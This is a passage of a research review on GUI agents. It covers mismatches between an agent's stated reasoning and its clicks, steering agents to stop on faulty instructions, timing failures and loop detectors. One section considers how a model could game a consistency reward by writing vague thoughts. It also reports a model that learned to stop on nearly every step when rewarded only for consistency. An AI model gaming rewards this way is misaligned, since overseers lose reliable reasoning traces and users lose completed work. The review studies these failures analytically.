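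None of these rates measures awareness–action mismatches, because the scoring covers only the action. A model that overlooks a conflict gets the same score as one that describes it and clicks anyway. Huang and colleagues identified the mismatch by reading outputs, as Shayegani and colleagues did.

They also use the term loosely in their main example. The user asks for a square canvas of 1024 by 1024 pixels in a drawing app, where the only square option is 1920 by 1920. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, wrote that no option was labelled with the requested size, that the square one was closest, and that it should click that one to see whether it was the intended choice. It then clicked that option. The agent should have reported the conflict, but this isn't a thought–action misalignment because it did what it had said it would do.

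### Steering the model towards stopping

Huang and colleagues also tried to change this behaviour in five open models by editing their hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes its input. They recorded the hidden state h just before the model began its response, for 600 faulty instructions and for the sensible instructions they were based on. They extracted a direction d for each kind of conflict from the differences between the two sets. They then fed the model two ready-made responses to the same prompt, one that stopped and one that clicked, and extracted a direction v pointing from clicking towards stopping.

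While the model works, a gate compares its hidden state with each d and opens if they are similar enough:

cos(h, d) > θ

If either gate opens, the system adds v to the hidden state in selected layers of the network:

h′ = h + αv

Here θ is the threshold and α the strength of the push. If neither gate opens, the hidden state stays as it was. The full method, ConflictGuard, combines this steering with the prompt to check the instruction. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rates in percent were:

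| Setting | Self-contradictory | Contradicts the screen | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.61 | 13.16 | 74.22 |
| Prompt only | 39.42 | 42.22 | 73.22 |
| Steering only | 43.19 | 53.43 | 71.00 |
| Both | 68.98 | 71.17 | 70.78 |

Averaged over the five models, the full method raised the rate of correct stops from 6.91% to 58.63%, while success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.77% to 73.15%. Steering alone was unreliable. On the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, it brought correct stops to only 16.79% and 12.01% for the two kinds of conflict, compared with 84.18% and 71.40% when combined with the prompt. The gate also matters, since Qwen3-VL-8B's success on ordinary instructions dropped to 46.2% when Huang and colleagues steered the model on every input.

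Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt makes the model aware of the conflict and the steering turns that awareness into a decision to stop. That is plausible, but the steering probably changes the thought as well. The ready-made responses contained different thoughts, one that the instruction was contradictory and the other that it was valid, and the steering continues while the model writes its own thought. When the researchers extended the steering to earlier layers, Qwen3-VL-8B repeatedly wrote that the query was contradictory. So the experiment shows that changing a model's internal state can make it stop, but not that the steering aligned the action with an unchanged thought.

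A smaller test used multi-step tasks in which the problem appeared only partway through, as with the canvas. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 1 of 50 such tasks unaided, 6 with the prompt and 18 with the full method. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the model on faulty instructions. It handled 88.85% of self-contradictory instructions on single screenshots, but stopped correctly in only 1 of the 50 longer tasks. A good score on single screenshots therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop in the middle of a run.

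### Sound thoughts and malformed commands

Some apparent contradictions arise between the model's output and the software that executes it. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, ran two agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of working websites that researchers host themselves. One agent chose each action as it went, and the other wrote a full plan first. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and read the pages as text rather than as screenshots.

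In one run, the agent reasoned that it should scroll down, but the log records the executed action as "None". The model had written "scroll [direction=down]" instead of "scroll [down]", the format the harness accepted, so its chosen action matched its thought but had the wrong syntax. In another run, the command was correctly formatted, but the executed action was still "None", for no visible reason. The harness may have been at fault, but the log doesn't show whether it was.

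A judging model classified the planned action as matching the executed one in 82.45% of steps for the step-by-step agent and 89.89% for the planning agent. The remaining 10% to 18% can't all be counted as malformed commands, because Shahnovsky and Dror don't break the mismatches down by cause and some may be judging errors. They also ran the model at a temperature of 1.0 to encourage exploration. This setting makes less likely wording more common, and may well have produced more formatting mistakes than a lower temperature would have.

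Such mistakes could end a run, because the harness stopped it after three invalid commands in a row. Retrying sometimes worked, but at other times the agent repeated the action until it hit the limit. About a fifth of all actions were repeats.

Steering can also cause formatting errors. When Huang and colleagues set α to 8 or more, Qwen3-VL-8B could correctly decide to stop but then write the stop command in the wrong format. Someone reading the thought would expect the run to end, but the harness might not be able to carry out the command.

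Many harnesses have problems of their own. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 335 failures in the versions of 40 open-source GUI agents that were current in January 2026. In 25 of the 40, the software had defects in how it matched commands to the format its tools required.

In one of their examples, which involves no formatting error, an agent was sending a WhatsApp message through UI-TARS-desktop, which keeps a small transparent status window on the screen while it works. The agent typed the message and clicked where it saw the send button, but the status window was on top and received the click. The message was never sent, although the thought was sound and the click was in the right place.

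In 119 of the 335 cases, the software did the wrong thing without an error that stopped the run, which makes failures like this easy to miss. Shao and colleagues started from bug reports and then looked for the same defects in the other agents, so their figures measure how widespread the defects are in code, not how often a step fails.

After an action fails silently, the agent's next thought may describe a screen that isn't displayed. *MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, describes models that took a wrong action, stayed on the same page and carried on as if the next page had opened.

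### Screens that change while the model thinks

A correct, well-formed command can still fail if the screen changes before it arrives, as happened with the click on a sudden pop-up described earlier. *One Step, Four Clocks*, from November 2026, studies such failures with five tasks. In one task, a banner appears while the model is working and pushes the "Continue" button down, so the click lands on the banner.

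The paper separates four events: the interface changes, a new observation reaches the agent, the agent commits to an action, and the application receives it. Measuring only the delay from screenshot to click can hide the cause of a failure. In each of two runs, a click on a notification reached the application 400 milliseconds after the screenshot and missed. In the first, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click, so only faster delivery could have helped. In the second, it vanished before the agent committed, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so a newer screenshot could have prevented the miss.

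To check that timing is the cause, the researchers compared three conditions. In "Paused", the interface waits for the agent. In "Replay", the screen changes while the agent works, but an action that suited the first screen still counts as correct. In "Live", the action has to be right when it arrives. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, clicked a disappearing notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted 4. When it had to click a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second, it met the deadline, but its success rate still fell from 100% to 0% because it aimed at where the balloon had been.

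In a further test, the researchers kept the model call and the click timing the same and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. When the balloon moved at 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed and clicks based on the latest one always hit. The model's choice to click the balloon was right in both cases.

If the screen changes after the model sees it, an action can fail even though it matches the model's thought. In the notation introduced earlier, the executed action aₙ equals f(cₙ), the action the thought implies. The thought and the action both fit the screenshot oₙ, but the screen no longer looks like oₙ when the application receives the action. Training the model to follow its thoughts more closely wouldn't help, because it already follows them. To distinguish this failure from a thought–action mismatch, a log needs to record both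 the screen the model saw and the screen when the action arrives.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks, which leaves plenty of time for the screen to change. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in browsers, where the page can keep changing while the model reasons. The browser treats the agent's click like any other input and cannot check whether the page still matches what the agent saw. The tasks in *One Step, Four Clocks* trigger the change deliberately, so their success rates of 0% and 100% demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often ordinary pages change between screenshot and action.

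The obvious remedy is to run the model again on a newer screenshot, but that takes time too. The paper compares this with keeping the original action and with updating only the coordinates or typed text just before the agent commits. The table gives successes out of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B:

| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
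| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again works well if the screen then stays still. With the slow balloon, where every attempt had otherwise succeeded, it made every attempt fail because the second call added enough delay for the click to miss. Updating the action instead takes about a millisecond, but the researchers had to build a separate update method for each task.

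Updating the coordinates also doesn't help when the decision itself is no longer right. In a simulated trading task, the agent reads a signal to buy or sell, and the signal reverses after two seconds. Even with new coordinates, the agent would place the wrong order, so the model has to decide again, and the signal may reverse once more while it does.

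## Experiments that add, remove or retrain the reasoning

Recordings and live runs can show whether a model's thought and action agree, but not whether the thought helped to produce the action. The model might have chosen its click from the screenshot alone and written a thought that happens to fit. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

### Phone agents with reasoning on and off

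In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?*, Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four open models with and without reasoning. They used AndroidControl's recorded steps, AndroidWorld's live tasks and ScreenSpot, in which the model has to locate a described element on a phone screenshot. They had published an earlier version in March 2025, with "Agent" instead of "Agents" in the title.

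Reasoning raised accuracy on AndroidControl by only 0.75% on average and often lowered it on ScreenSpot. Gemini lost 28.7 points and Claude lost 16.1 when they had to give an element's outline as fractions of the screen size, but Claude gained 8.6 points when it only had to give the element's centre.

In live tests, the effect of reasoning depended on the model. Averaged across three agent designs on AndroidWorld, reasoning raised the success rate by 6.3 points for Claude and 4.6 for GLM-4.5V. It lowered the rate by about 3 points for Gemini, 4.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 14 for Qwen3-VL-4B. The smallest model tended to repeat itself within its reasoning, which may explain its large drop.

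These averages hide a lot of movement. The table shows Gemini's results on AndroidControl when it received only the overall goal, as percentages of all cases:

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right without reasoning | 32.5 | 8.4 |
| Wrong without reasoning | 10.2 | 48.9 |

The net gain is 1.8 points, but the result changed in 18.6% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning does affect the results, but that its benefits and drawbacks roughly cancel out. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since two runs of the same model can also differ. The two Gemini models were also released separately, so they differ in more than reasoning. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because it used one model with its thinking mode on or off.

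Zhang and colleagues read 67 AndroidControl cases that Claude got right without reasoning and wrong with it. They attributed about three-quarters of these errors to the benchmark, most often because Claude had chosen a valid action that differed from the recorded one. Only six errors (8.9%) were contradictions, in which Claude reasoned its way to the right action and then gave a different one.

The amount of reasoning made little difference either. With a newer model, GLM-4.6V, accuracy on AndroidControl was 70.3% without reasoning, 71.6% with a limit of 128 tokens, and 70.4% with no limit.

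### Why a long thought can spoil a click

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning makes clicks less accurate. They grouped models' answers on ScreenSpot-v2 by length and found that clicks were less accurate when answers were longer. Difficult screens could have caused both, so they also trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, on the same steps. One learned to write a long thought and then act, another learned only the action, and the third learned only to turn a described target into coordinates. Click accuracy got much worse in the first version, slightly worse in the second and slightly better in the third.

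Their explanation is that supervised training trains the model to predict every token of an example and weights each token equally. The average thought in the GUI-Libra data is 210 tokens long. If the action takes another 40 tokens and the coordinates take 10, the thought makes up 81% of the tokens the model is trained on and the coordinates less than 4%, even though a few wrong digits are enough to make the click miss.

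Yang and colleagues therefore gave the action tokens a weight of 2 and the coordinate tokens a weight of 4:

Loss = −[log p(thought) + 2 log p(action) + 4 log p(coordinates)] / (T + 2A + 4G)

Each log p is the log-probability the model assigns to that part of the example, given everything before it. T, A and G are the numbers of thought, action and coordinate tokens. In the example above, the denominator is 210 + 80 + 40 = 330, so the coordinates' share rises to 12% and the thought's share falls to 64%. The researchers also added a copy of each example without its thought, so the model also learned to act directly.

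After this supervised stage came reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and receives a reward for good ones. The table gives the percentage of correctly located targets on ScreenSpot-v2, with the same model writing a thought first or answering directly:

| Training | 3B, thought first | 3B, direct | 7B, thought first | 7B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with and without thoughts | 73.8 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 85.6 |
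| The same, with token weights | 76.2 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 86.8 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 83.4 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 88.5 |

Before reinforcement learning, the 3B model scored about 5 points lower when it wrote a thought. The model and the screens were the same in both columns, so the thought did affect the click, but by making it less accurate rather than by specifying where to click.

### Filtering out examples that contradict themselves

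The thought and action in a training example can contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found errors in the action type or coordinates of roughly 20% of AndroidControl's data. If the thought refers to one button but the recorded click is on another, the example trains the model to act inconsistently with its reasoning.

For GUI-Libra, a language model wrote a new thought and a description of the target for each recorded step. The model received the recorded action but could choose a different one if there was good reason. Two automatic checks then removed about half of the examples.

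In the first check, Qwen3-VL-8B attempted each step ten times, and the researchers dropped the step if fewer than 30% of the attempts matched the recorded action. This removes many labelling errors but can also remove correct but difficult steps. In the second check, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B drew a box around the described target, and the researchers kept the step only if the recorded click fell inside the box.

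Only the second check compares the language model's text with the recorded click, and it uses the target description rather than the thought, so a thought that recommends a different action could still pass. Filtering the supervised data raised a 3B model's accuracy on a corrected version of AndroidControl by 4.5 points when the model received only the overall goal. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the trained model's thoughts and actions agreed, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from fewer contradictions.

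### Leaving the thought out

Yang and colleagues also tested what happens without thoughts. They trained one version of the 3B model without any, and ran the normal version with its thoughts switched off. The success rates in percent were:

| Thoughts used in | Recorded web steps | Recorded phone steps, overall goal only | AndroidWorld, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and operation | 42.7 | 55.8 | 25.2 |
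| Training only | 42.5 | 52.0 | 18.3 |
| Neither | 43.4 | 48.7 | 12.2 |

Thoughts made almost no difference on the recorded web steps, but in live runs the model without thoughts completed less than half as many tasks as the model with them. A likely reason is that only a live agent has to recover from its own mistakes.

The middle row is the most useful because only the output at run time changed, but it may overstate the effect of removing the thought. The drop from 25.2% to 18.3% on AndroidWorld is only about eight of its 116 tasks, and some of that could be luck. The reinforcement learning stage also rewarded the format only when the output contained a thought, so switching the thought off made the model use a format it hadn't been trained on at that stage.

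The version from before reinforcement learning is a fairer test because it had trained on both formats. Without thoughts, its success rate on AndroidWorld fell from 13.0% to 8.7%, a difference of about five tasks, but its score on the recorded web steps rose from 32.0% to 37.1%.

If written thoughts help, the benefit may come from the extra computation of generating them rather than from their wording. *RISE* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written thought with eight extra positions at the end of the input, where the model can do computation but writes nothing. Training brings the internal states at these positions closer to those of a second copy of the model that has read a written thought.

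With unwritten reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3% on the corrected AndroidControl data. A GUI-Libra model that wrote its thoughts scored 56.8%, but it hadn't gone through GUI-Libra's reinforcement learning stage. The finished GUI-Libra-8B scored 64.3% on the same test in Yang and colleagues' paper, so the comparison doesn't show that unwritten reasoning is better.

In a more informative ablation, Liu and colleagues averaged scores over two tests of locating targets. Ordinary training on actions scored 75.3%. Adding the eight positions without any information from written thoughts raised this to 78.4%, and the full method reached 79.1%. So most of the benefit on single screens came from the extra positions rather than the content of the written thoughts. Liu and colleagues didn't test live tasks, where GUI-Libra's thoughts helped most.

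A model like this writes no thoughts, so its actions can't contradict them. It is also faster, taking 3.1 seconds per action on one test compared with 15.7 for GUI-Libra. But anyone supervising it has no explanation to read, and misses the cases in which a contradiction between thought and action would have been a warning.

### Rewarding agreement

In GUI-Libra's reinforcement learning stage, 90% of the reward depends on the action, 10% on the format, and none on the content of the thought. A model could write that it will click Cancel, then click Save, and still receive the full reward if Save was the correct action.

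In May 2026, Hu and colleagues added a reward for consistency. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on ordinary phone steps and on "traps", in which they had altered the screenshot or the instruction so that the original action no longer made sense. In a trap, the agent should go back, return to the home screen or stop. After supervised training on both kinds of step, the model went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

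r = 0.85 × (action match) + 0.15 × (consistency)

To score consistency, a rule searches the thought for the intended type of action and for details such as the text to type or the direction of a swipe. It compares these with the executed action and gives a score s from −1 to 1. The consistency reward is (s + 1)/2, which ranges from 0 to 1.

In the following invented cases, the correct action is to type "Lisbon", and the model does so each time:

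| Thought | s | Consistency | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I type Lisbon into the search box." | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| "I continue with the task." | 0 | 0.5 | 0.925 |
| "I go back to the previous screen." | −1 | 0 | 0.850 |

Hu and colleagues tested this reward with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with their own modification of GRPO. The test set had 677 traps and 954 ordinary steps.

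| Method | Reward | Success on traps | Success on ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Action only | 76.81% | 66.14% |
| Standard | Action and consistency | 78.29% | 64.36% |
| Modified | Action only | 78.58% | 66.35% |
| Modified | Action and consistency | 80.21% | 65.62% |

With the standard method, adding the consistency reward led the model to solve 10 more traps but get 17 more ordinary steps wrong. With the modified method, the model solved 11 more traps and got 7 more ordinary steps wrong. These differences are small enough that another training run might give a different balance.

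Agreement improved more clearly. The share of contradictory steps fell from 26.7% to 16.3% with the standard method and from 23.0% to 17.2% with the modified method. But Hu and colleagues measured this with the same rule that gave the reward, so the model may have learned to match its actions to its reasoning, or only to use words that the rule recognises. They mention a manual audit but give no figures from it.

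### Could a model hide in vague thoughts?

A vague thought earns half marks for consistency whatever the model does next, so a model might learn to write nothing that the rule can check. Whether that pays depends on how often its specific thoughts match its actions. If they match with probability q and contradict otherwise, the expected consistency reward is:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

A vague thought earns 0.5, so vagueness pays only when q is below one half. (The rule also gives scores in between, so this is an approximation.)

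Before any training, the model was below that point, with q at about 0.40 (the rule found 40.1% of its steps consistent and 59.3% contradictory). After supervised training, q was about 0.72, and a specific thought had the higher expected reward. This suggests that the order of training matters, because reinforcement learning with this reward would have favored vague thoughts if it had started from the original model.

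The results show no sign of such an escape. The share of thoughts that the rule scored as neutral was 1.6% with the action reward alone and 1.0% with the consistency reward added. With the modified method, the shares were 2.5% and 2.4%, respectively.

The model could also avoid the penalty less visibly, by writing thoughts too vague to be useful. Hu and colleagues describe a rule that checks the type of action, typed text and swipe direction, but they don't mention checking which button a click is for. "I tap the button" followed by a tap would probably count as consistent wherever the tap lands, so the thought wouldn't appear among the neutral ones. Comparing how many thoughts name a specific target before and after training would show whether this happens.

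Agreement between reasoning and action is also of little use if the model can achieve it by doing less. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only consistency, success on ordinary steps fell to 5.7%, while the model chose the right type of action in 98.2% of traps. It had apparently learned to leave the screen or stop nearly every time, because those actions are easy to state and then carry out.

### The shortcut account

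Dong and colleagues proposed that the reversed gap on AITZ comes from a "shortcut", in which the model chooses an action directly from the screen and bypasses the thought. Supervised training could create such a shortcut. Suppose a "Save changes?" dialog appears in 100 training examples, and the person clicked Save in 95 of them. Each example includes a thought that names the right button. The model could learn to read the button from the thought, or it could learn that this dialog usually means Save. Once it has learned the second rule, using the thought can improve only the remaining five predictions, so training does little to make the model depend on the thought. If a user later asks the agent to discard the changes, the model might write that it should discard them but still click Save.

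When the training data contains actions but no thoughts, the link is even weaker. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) points out that such training shapes the reasoning only through the action that follows, so a correct action can come with a plausible explanation that nothing on the screen supports. Often the real justification isn't visible yet. A person who taps "System" in a settings menu may know what the submenu contains, but the model sees it only in the next screenshot.

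Several results fit the shortcut account. On phone steps that came with their own instructions, GUI-Libra's 3B model reached 89.5% with its thoughts and 88.2% without them. At least on simple steps, then, the model can choose the action without a written thought. *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025) also describes the reasoning of current models as shallow, with thoughts that mostly match the wording of the instruction. Such thoughts give the model no information beyond what is in the instruction.

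Hu and colleagues' traps provide weaker support. When they trained the model without traps, it solved only 16.8% of them, because it usually carried on with the familiar action. In one case, they had removed the "Install" button from the screenshot, and an agent clicked where the button would normally be. This looks like a memorised habit, but the agent also wrote that it needed to click "Install", so the habit had affected its thought as well as its action, rather than bypassing the thought.

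In live tests on AndroidWorld, GUI-Libra did worse without the thought, which counts against the strong version of the account, that the thought never influences the action. The reversed gap on AITZ is also uncertain evidence, given the judging model's error rate.

### Replacing the thought

Even perfect agreement between thought and action wouldn't prove that the thought caused the action, since both could come from the same reading of the screen. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026), GPT-5.4 received web pages on which the screenshot conflicted with a text list of the page's elements. The model clicked the wrong element in 65% of cases when its stated belief followed the list, compared with 26% when its belief followed the screenshot. Belief and click are clearly correlated, but some pages may have made the list more convincing, which would affect both.

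A direct test replaces the thought and keeps the instruction, history and screenshot the same. The closest experiments come from outside GUI control. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers transplanted reasoning that favoured a different action and then made the model choose. The model then gave the action favoured by the new reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the original action 0.13 to 0.17, so the content of the reasoning steered the choice in these agents. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. Any such test needs this kind of control, because an interruption alone can change the result.

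A strong influence of reasoning on action isn't always desirable. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong argument into 400 choices from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, and 28.25% of the time after it was trained to compare good and bad actions. Whenever the trained model chose correctly, its action contradicted the inserted argument, so a measure of thought–action agreement would count the improvement as a fault. The trained model still used its own reasoning to some extent, since its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% without that reasoning.

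The results also depend on what replaces the original reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a test that inserts the same thought at every navigation decision. The thought mentions a right-turn exit sign and ends with a decision to turn right. If the scene has no such sign, a model that ignores the thought may be doing so only because the thought is false. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes changing one step of the reasoning and letting the model rewrite the rest. This is closer to normal operation, but the model can correct the error along the way, and the action then provides little evidence of how much it depended on the changed step.

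*Agent-ScanKit* (2025) applied a related method to 19 open GUI agents. One of its tests inserts the wrong instruction "Click the Amazon APP". This changes the task the model receives without editing its thought, so the test can't show whether the action bypasses the thought.

For a GUI agent, a direct test of the shortcut account could use the "Save changes?" dialog. Researchers would give the model the same input twice, once with a thought that names Save and once with a thought that names Discard. The instruction would have to leave both choices open, so that neither thought is obviously wrong. The effect of the thought is then:

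P(click Discard | thought names Discard) − P(click Discard | thought names Save)

A value near 1 would mean that the thought determines the click, and a value near 0 would mean that it has little or no effect. To keep poor aim from affecting the result, the researchers would record the button nearest to each click. They would also have to run the test before and after supervised training. If shortcuts come from that training, the value should fall after it, especially on dialogs that resemble those in the training data.

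## Loops in live runs and attempts to interrupt them

Recorded tasks can't reveal action loops, so most evidence of loops comes from live runs. Estimates of how common loops are depend heavily on how researchers count them.

The simplest rule counts an action as a repetition if it matches the previous one. A script can apply this rule to a list of commands without screenshots, but it counts useful scrolling as repetition and misses an agent that keeps opening and closing the same menu. A stricter rule also requires that nothing changed. *DeLoop* (2026) applies such a rule to text-based tool calls, counting a step as a repeat if the same call has already returned the same result. Screenshots are harder to compare than text because a clock or a blinking cursor can make two otherwise identical screens differ, so a rule for GUI agents needs to allow for small differences.

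Researchers can also detect loops by counting how often the same screen recurs, regardless of the actions taken, or by having a model read the last few steps and decide whether the agent is stuck. A model can recognise a cycle of any length, but it can also wrongly flag an agent that is only waiting.

Some loops are obvious under any of these rules. In *Browser_subagent getting stuck in a screenshot loop on static pages*, a user of Google's AI developer forum described a browser agent that kept taking screenshots of an unchanged page until it ran out of tokens or time, even though the images were identical bit for bit. This is one user's report, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

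### How often agents repeat themselves

Shahnovsky and Dror measured repetition in their two text-based web agents. Their "Repetitiveness Rate" is confusing because a higher score means less repetition:

Repetitiveness Rate = 1 − average over tasks of (repeated actions / all actions)

The step-by-step agent scored 0.79 and the planning agent 0.81, so on average 21% and 19% of the actions in a task were repeats.

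The paper's worked example doesn't match its definition of a repeated action. In the example, an agent takes six actions, including two consecutive clicks on the same filter. The paper counts both clicks as repeats, which gives a score of about 0.66. Under the definition, an action is a repeat only if it is identical to the one before it, so only the second click counts and the score should be 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The instructions given to the model that counted the repeats match the definition, so the 21% and 19% figures are probably based on it too.

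The planning agent repeated a lower percentage of its actions, but it may have repeated more actions per task because its runs were longer. It averaged 20.2 actions per task, compared with 15.0 for the step-by-step agent and 7.9 for a person. If the percentages were similar on short and long tasks, the planning agent repeated about 3.8 actions per task and the step-by-step agent about 3.2. The harness stopped a run when the agent repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page, so both percentages would presumably have been higher without that limit.

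*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) measured how often agents that work from screenshots exactly repeated their previous action on OSWorld. It tested three open models from 2025 that are small enough to run on local hardware. Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its previous action on 32.12% of steps, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on 29.79% and OpenCUA-7B on 7.09%. Although OpenCUA-7B repeated actions least, it completed the fewest tasks and more often failed by announcing too early that it had finished.

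### The three tiers of the Loop Breaker

*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a loop detector for GUI agents. It introduces VLAA-GUI, a framework in which a model called the Manager chooses every action on the screen and can hand work to helpers that write code, search the web or locate buttons. A component called the Loop Breaker checks for loops after each action.

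It uses two counters. With aₙ for the action at step n and oₙ for the screenshot before it, they are:

Aₙ = the number of steps i in {n−1, n} where aᵢ = aₙ and oᵢ₊₁ ≈ oᵢ

Sₙ = the number of steps i in {n−2, n−1, n} where oᵢ ≈ oₙ

The sign ≈ means that two screens look the same. A counts how many of the last two actions were the same action on the same target with no visible effect, and S counts how many of the last three screens match the current one. The thresholds, 2 for A and 3 for S, are the highest values the counters can reach, so a single different action or screen prevents an alarm.

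In Tier 1, when A reaches 2, the Manager must switch to another way of interacting, for example from a keyboard shortcut to a menu. In Tier 2, when S reaches 3 and the agent has made no progress, it must change its whole strategy, perhaps by editing the file with code instead of going through menus. In Tier 3, a separate call to the same model reviews the recent steps and answers "keep" or "switch", but is not allowed to suggest a particular action. If the answer is "switch", the Manager is ordered to choose something other than the repeated action.

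The paper defines the first two tiers with formulas, but the system implements them as written rules in the Manager's prompt. The stuck model therefore has to detect on its own that two screens match. Tier 3 at least makes the check in a separate call, though with the same underlying model.

### Two loops, step by step

In the letter run, the agent clicks "Save" at steps 5 to 8. The table gives A after each click and S for the screenshot that follows it:

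| Step | Action | Visible effect | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Click "Save" | None | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Click "Save" | The read-only notice appears | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Click "Save" | None | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | Click "Save" | None | 2 | 3 |

Both counters reach their thresholds after step 8, when the run is already over. They will always do so together in a simple loop like this, because two useless clicks leave three identical screens, counting the one before the first click. The agent would then have to change its way of interacting and its strategy at once, so the first two tiers don't really escalate here. Tier 2 adds to tier 1 only when several different actions fail to change the screen.

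The Tier 3 reviewer could intervene sooner. It is prompted to check whether the agent has made the same attempt at least twice, and by step 7 the agent has clicked "Save" three times. A "switch" at that point would leave one step to try something else, such as opening the File menu to save a copy. None of the tiers would detect the wrong margin, because the agent made that mistake only once.

Now suppose that the agent is looking for a setting that isn't in the Format menu. It opens the menu, closes it with Escape and opens it again:

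| Step | Action | Screen afterwards | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "Format" | Menu open | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Press Escape | Menu closed | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Click "Format" | Menu open | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Press Escape | Menu closed | 0 | 2 |

A stays at 0 because every action changes the screen. S never gets past 2 because the screen in between is always different. The agent could go on like this for a hundred steps without triggering Tier 1 or Tier 2, so Tier 3, whose prompt mentions repeated cycles, has to catch the loop.

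Counting over the last five screens instead of three would detect this cycle, since the closed menu would appear three times. But it would also flag an agent that sensibly returns to the same file list after processing each file. Even the existing rule can raise a false alarm when the agent is right to wait for a slow installation and the screen stays the same. The Manager then has to recognise that waiting counts as progress. Han and colleagues didn't try other thresholds or test the tiers separately, so it is unclear how much each tier contributes.

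### Results with and without the Loop Breaker

Han and colleagues ran VLAA-GUI on 361 OSWorld tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which date from late 2025 and early 2026. With a limit of 100 steps, the Loop Breaker made loops less common for both models:

| | Gemini 3 Flash, without | Gemini 3 Flash, with | Sonnet 4.6, without | Sonnet 4.6, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks that included a loop | 20.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 9.1% |
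| Steps wasted in loops | 4.9% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

The changes are small when counted in tasks. Based on the success rates, the number of failed tasks with a loop fell from about 25 to about 18 for Gemini and from about 12 to 9 for Sonnet.

Even without the Loop Breaker, fewer than one step in twenty was part of a loop, whereas the two Qwen models in Lee and Choi's tests repeated their previous action on about three steps in ten. The models differ a lot in ability, and many repeated actions aren't loops, so the figures don't conflict. But Han and colleagues don't explain how they identified loops for this comparison. If they looked for the same signs that the first two tiers use, they would have missed agents that alternated between two screens.

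Fewer loops didn't always mean more completed tasks. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Step limit | Gemini 3 Flash, without | Gemini 3 Flash, with | Sonnet 4.6, without | Sonnet 4.6, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49.30 | 43.15 | 62.70 | 64.13 |
| 50 | 58.90 | 63.14 | 69.67 | 71.11 |
| 100 | 66.95 | 68.77 | 71.63 | 71.67 |

Removing the Loop Breaker lowered Gemini's score by 4.24 points (about 15 tasks) at 50 steps, but lowered Sonnet's by only 0.04 points (a fraction of one task's credit) at 100 steps. Sonnet looped less to begin with, and with 100 steps it could apparently get out of most loops without help.

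The Loop Breaker helped Gemini more on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks. With a limit of 50 steps, Gemini's success rate was 60.4% with the Loop Breaker and 52.6% without it. With a limit of 100 steps, the rates were 61.0% and 55.8%. On both benchmarks, the benefit shrank when the agent had more steps, as one would expect if loops cause failures mainly by using up the step limit.

At 15 steps, however, the Loop Breaker lowered Gemini's success rate on OSWorld by 6.15 points. Han and colleagues suggest that changing approach takes steps that the agent can't spare under such a tight limit. This is plausible, since an agent that abandons a menu for the command line has to start again with perhaps six steps left. The rules may instead have stopped some retries that would have worked. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to read the runs in which the Loop Breaker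 intervened.

The Loop Breaker also uses more computation. On a subset of 60 tasks, adding it to a basic version of the system cut the average number of actions per task from 16.8 to 14.3 but raised the number of model calls from 28.4 to at least 41.5, because a reviewer looks at the run after every action. The success rate rose from 65.05% to 69.00%, a gain of about two tasks. Adding the Loop Breaker to CoAct-1, another agent framework, raised the success rate by 0.93 points, or about half a task.

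### Stuck, or wrongly convinced of success

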